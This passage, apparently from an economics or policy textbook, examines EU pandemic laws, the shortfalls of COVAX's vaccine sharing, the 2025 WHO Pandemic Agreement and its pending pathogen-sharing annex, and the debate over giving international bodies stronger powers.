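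The second law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2372* (2022), rests on Article 122(1) of the EU treaty, which lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without a vote in the European Parliament. This made the law quicker to pass, but it gave the only directly elected EU body no say in it.

In January 2021 the European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's first response to the virus. It noted that the EU has limited powers in public health and had allocated 3% of its annual budget to health measures against the virus by mid-2020. The Court considered it too early to judge whether those measures worked, but thought the experience could inform any change in the EU's powers. In 2024 it found that the laws passed since then had fixed many of the weaknesses, and it called for closer coordination between the agencies and the Commission's new health emergency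 department. A third report, of September 2025, dealt with drug shortages. According to its title, as listed in the European Parliament's *Critical Medicines Act*, EU measures helped, "but structural problems remain".

### COVAX: doses promised and delivered

The WHO faces the same problems with 194 members and no court. Its largest attempt at sharing scarce supplies was COVAX, which it launched in 2020 with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, a fund for developing them. Rich countries could buy through COVAX, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX was meant to be a single large buyer for the world and planned to give every participant enough vaccine for a fifth of its population before anyone received more.

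| Promise | What arrived |
|---|---|
| 2 billion doses from COVAX by the end of 2021 | The billionth dose in mid-January 2022 |
| 190 million more doses by the end of June 2021, mostly from India | Missing, after India held back exports |
| More than 1 billion doses donated by rich countries, as pledged by September 2021 | Less than 15% at that date |
| No fixed total for the whole programme | Nearly 2 billion doses by its close in December 2023 |

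COVAX suffered from two of the failures that the EU's rules are meant to prevent. Most rich countries made their own deals with manufacturers first rather than rely on the joint purchase, and some, including Canada and Britain, then drew doses from COVAX as well. COVAX was late in the queue because it raised its money late and because countries with their own contracts gained nothing by waiting with the others.

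The other failure was an export limit. COVAX had relied on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, and India stopped nearly all vaccine exports in March 2021 as a severe wave began there. By the test of the prudent reserve, this decision is hard to condemn in April and May, when India was the hit region and its people needed the doses at least as much as anyone else. Exports resumed only in November, long after the wave had fallen, although most Indians were still not fully vaccinated.

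The donations are a clearer case of hoarding. In September 2021, when about 2% of people in low-income countries had received a dose, some rich countries were already planning third doses. Donated doses often arrived close to their expiry date. According to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because they would soon expire. Rich countries lost little by donating doses they would otherwise have wasted, but doses so close to expiry also saved few lives.

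COVAX still delivered vaccines on a larger scale than any earlier scheme, and Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries. But it could not make governments keep their pledges.

### What the Pandemic Agreement asks of governments

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly in response to that experience. The agreement would legally bind countries that ratify it, but many of its provisions would only require them to consider certain measures.

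| Matter | What governments accept | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National stockpiles | They should avoid stocks that unnecessarily exceed expected domestic needs | Each judges its own needs |
| Sharing what they buy | They consider setting aside part of their purchases for countries that lack enough | They must consider it, not do it |
| Trade limits | Emergency measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary | No outright ban, no court with automatic powers |
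| Supply network | The WHO coordinates a global network for supply and logistics | Governments choose what to contribute |
| Products for the WHO | Manufacturers in the pathogen system supply part of their output | Binding through contracts, once the annex exists |

The rule on stockpiles defines excess relative to domestic needs. A country that keeps every mask it might conceivably use at home therefore complies, even if it is hoarding masks that would save far more lives elsewhere. The rule rules out only stock that a purely selfish country has no use for and little reason to hold anyway.

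The agreement also denies the WHO any authority to direct national laws or to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Much of the public opposition had been to these powers, which no draft gave the WHO.

### Samples in exchange for products

Only the last row of the table contains a firm obligation, and it cannot yet take effect. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and it enters into force after 60 ratifications. Governments missed the original date for the annex, May 2026. On 13 November 2026 they reaffirmed their aim of finishing it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

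Under the bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that use them provide benefits in return. In a pandemic emergency, participating companies would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products by risk and need. Companies made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and 20% of that would have been 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target for the year.

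An invented example shows why the two sides must settle this before an outbreak. Suppose that sharing a sample harms the source country as much as losing 10 lives would, through lost trade and travel. South Africa faced travel bans within days of reporting the Omicron variant in November 2021. In the example, the sample speeds up vaccines that save 100 lives in the countries that make them. If those countries then send the source country its share of the doses, they save 30 lives there and lose 25 at home.

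If the source country shares its virus sample and the vaccine makers' countries share the vaccine, the source country gains 20 and the vaccine makers' countries gain 75. But once the vaccine makers' countries have the sample, they do better by keeping the vaccine. The source country foresees this and delays sharing the sample, which leaves both sides worse off. A contract that manufacturers sign before they receive any sample removes this temptation, because they then owe the doses even if their governments would rather keep them. The WHO has used such contracts for influenza since 2011, after Indonesia refused to share its samples, and has secured promises of about a tenth of future pandemic influenza vaccine through them.

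Governments have yet to agree on how binding each half of the bargain should be. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described the September round for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. Delegations had moved closer to agreeing that a country that finds a pathogen would assess the risk, notify the WHO, and then release the material through designated laboratories with a permanent identifier. They had not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty, and whether they do will depend on the benefits on offer.

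Many developed countries wanted pathogens reported within 24 hours of being identified. The EU reportedly feared that a country would stay silent about a pathogen that posed no active risk. Others wanted to assess the risk first, arguing that a virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. Some developed countries also wanted samples from smaller outbreaks but would not commit to sharing products until a pandemic. One developing-country delegate said that without benefits at the early stages, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". This position is reasonable, since drugs in the influenza models are most valuable when they reach the source before the virus spreads.

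Even with a finished annex, governments could still block vaccine exports, as they did when COVAX's first deliveries were disrupted. The contracts bind manufacturers, not the governments of the countries where their factories are, and the agreement's only protection against export bans is its weak wording on trade restrictions. Production in more countries would help, because a single ban would then block a smaller share of supply. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and so is not part of the agreement, though its companies could still choose to sign contracts.

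### Whether to give these bodies stronger powers

Supporters of stronger powers argue that members can break a promise to lend, so a body that could enforce the agreement would make them all better off. In the game between North and South, each region would then save 13.5 lives instead of none. Members who trust the rule can also keep smaller reserves and spend the money on something else. Members of Parliament from small countries, such as Sokol, have the most to gain, because a small country cannot outbid a large one or threaten to refuse it help next time.

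The type of power matters more than supporters usually allow. If the EU could order members to lend by a majority vote during the epidemic, the vote would often go the wrong way. With five countries hit and 22 spared, the spared countries would have an easy majority, and each would do better by keeping its machines. When most countries are hit, they could vote to take machines from the last spared ones, whose own waves may be a week away. Central power helps when members agree on the rule before they know who will need help, then leave a body with no region of its own to apply it, as the EU does with rescEU.

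Opponents object that such a body does not answer to the people who lose out from its decisions. A patient's family in Bavaria can vote against a minister who gave away ventilators, but not against a Commission official. The EU treaty accordingly leaves national governments to organise health care and allocate money within it. The objection is stronger for the emergency law of 2022, which ministers adopted without a vote in the European Parliament. Italy, the country that most needed its neighbours' masks in 2020, abstained on the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, citing national sovereignty over health.

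Accountability to local voters is also why a leader puts α so low, so defending it partly means defending the cause of the problem. But another objection does not depend on selfishness, which is that a central authority's mistakes can affect every member at once. When the Commission's first mask tender failed, governments that had ordered separately still had supplies on the way, and the ECDC's underestimate would have done more harm if every country had been obliged to act on it. Members also know more about their own hospitals than Brussels or Geneva does.

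These objections are strongest against a power to take equipment that local taxpayers bought, and weakest against a reserve that members funded jointly, because using the reserve takes no machine from a hospital that was counting on it. But a reserve is expensive, and parliaments that resent losing control are seldom eager to pay for an alternative.

Members can also leave, and a country spared by one wave may do so before the next if a rule requires it to give up too much. Kocherlakota's condition limits sharing between households in the same way. The WHO lost its largest donor in 2026 even though it had no power to give that donor orders.
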